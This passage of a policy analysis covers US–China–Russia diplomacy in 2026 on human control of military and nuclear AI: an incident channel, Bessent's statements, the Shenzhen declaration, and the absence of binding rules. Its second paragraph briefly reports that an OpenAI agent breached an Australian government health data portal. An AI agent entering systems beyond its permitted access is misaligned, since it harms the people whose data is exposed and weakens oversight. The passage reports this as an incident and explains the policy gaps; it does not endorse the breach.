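Officials chose something close to Xiao's suggestion. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the announcement, adds that the White House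 did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

The link to experts is plausible because Colin Kahl and Tianjiao Jiang of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already proposed common incident categories and a military hotline. But events also gave officials their own reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in that summer, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant VOA interviewed, thought such intrusions would be a likely reason for a call. He added that both governments would first need laws or rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents.

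According to VOA, Melanie Sisson of Brookings raised nuclear command and thought that news of an incident affecting it should quickly reach both leaders. The channel's political sponsors were officials who mainly handle economic relations. Bessent had arranged the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Their involvement may help with incidents at AI companies, but a treasury department does not run nuclear forces or decide what the military's cyber tools may attack.

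In New York on 10 November, Bessent previewed the next summit. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. It is unclear whether their meeting was the exchange that the White House had promised by November.

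After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He also said AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding should cover nuclear launches, which are plainly major military actions. It also covers conventional operations, so it is much wider than the promise Biden obtained.

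In other ways, however, the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than Biden's agreement. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Taken literally, Bessent's sentence even describes the software as making the decision, though he may have been speaking loosely. Biden's agreement appeared in both governments' summaries of the meeting, whereas VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the Shenzhen understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That could refer to civilian AI as easily as to missiles. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported on 28 November that neither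 side had explained how the agreement would work.

The leaders may have discussed nuclear command in private, but AI and nuclear weapons appear as separate subjects in the public accounts. Bessent also described a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear arsenals, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. They repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention AI. A year earlier, the Strategic Foresight Group and the Future of Life Institute had suggested that all five recognised nuclear powers follow up that sentence with a short promise of human control.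 The leaders of three of those powers signed the Shenzhen declaration without that promise.

Their dialogue could still take up AI. But it has no timetable, and Putin told reporters that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

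### What governments left aside

Governments have not agreed on definitions of human control or of the actions that are "critical" to a nuclear decision. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary lists the two sides' terms separately, and the 2026 summits did not produce a common list either. Even the name of the technology is uncertain, as the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but two months later Xinhua still reported Xi as talking about AI. Su and colleagues explain that agreement is difficult partly because nuclear-armed states authorise launches in different ways and disclose different amounts about how they do it. Russia has given a more direct reason in talks on conventional weapons, saying it considers it inappropriate to negotiate degrees of human involvement.

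Governments have adopted few limits on decision support beyond the word "informing" in the 2022 wording. For example, software might choose which intelligence reports a president sees and write a one-page summary of them. The 2022 wording requires a person to be involved if that job counts as critical. The Biden–Xi statement and the 2024 law do not cover such software, because it neither makes the decision nor carries it out. Resolution 80/23 would apply if the software belonged to the command system, but a government could meet its request by assigning an officer to oversee the software. None of these texts requires the president to receive a second assessment prepared without the software, which was one of the main suggestions from Pugwash's Rome workshop.

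Kimball reports that in October 2024 the head of US nuclear forces said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". He also saw a chance to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. Experts who want to keep the two apart are asking his command to give up something it regards as a benefit. The command's view helps to explain why Washington promises human involvement but does not limit the software, though it is not evidence that the benefit exists.

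No nuclear-armed state has publicly adopted Saltini's pause on high-risk models. The governments that signed the 2023 statement from The Hague warned that using AI too early, without enough research and testing, could cause unintended harm, but also that failing to adopt it in time "may result in a military disadvantage". A pause addresses the first danger but accepts the second, so a government that expects its rivals to continue will be reluctant to adopt one.

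Trump was blunter at the summit in Shenzhen, where he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI because such rules would destroy its potential. He also said he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. The two remarks are compatible if he meant guardrails that each government chooses for itself, which would fit every American promise since 2022. He objected to rules on AI in general, so his objection does not directly explain why Washington hasn't paused AI in nuclear command.

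Governments have not negotiated a binding prohibition. The State Department said in 2023 that its declaration was meant to begin building an international consensus on responsible behaviour. Kimball reports that the major military powers have generally resisted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, although many states and the UN secretary-general have called for them. Even the least demanding ban, on letting a machine decide to launch, exists only in separate national statements and non-binding texts. The nuclear-armed governments that made those statements say they already follow the rule, so a treaty would do little to reduce their capabilities, but it would let other states ask how they comply.
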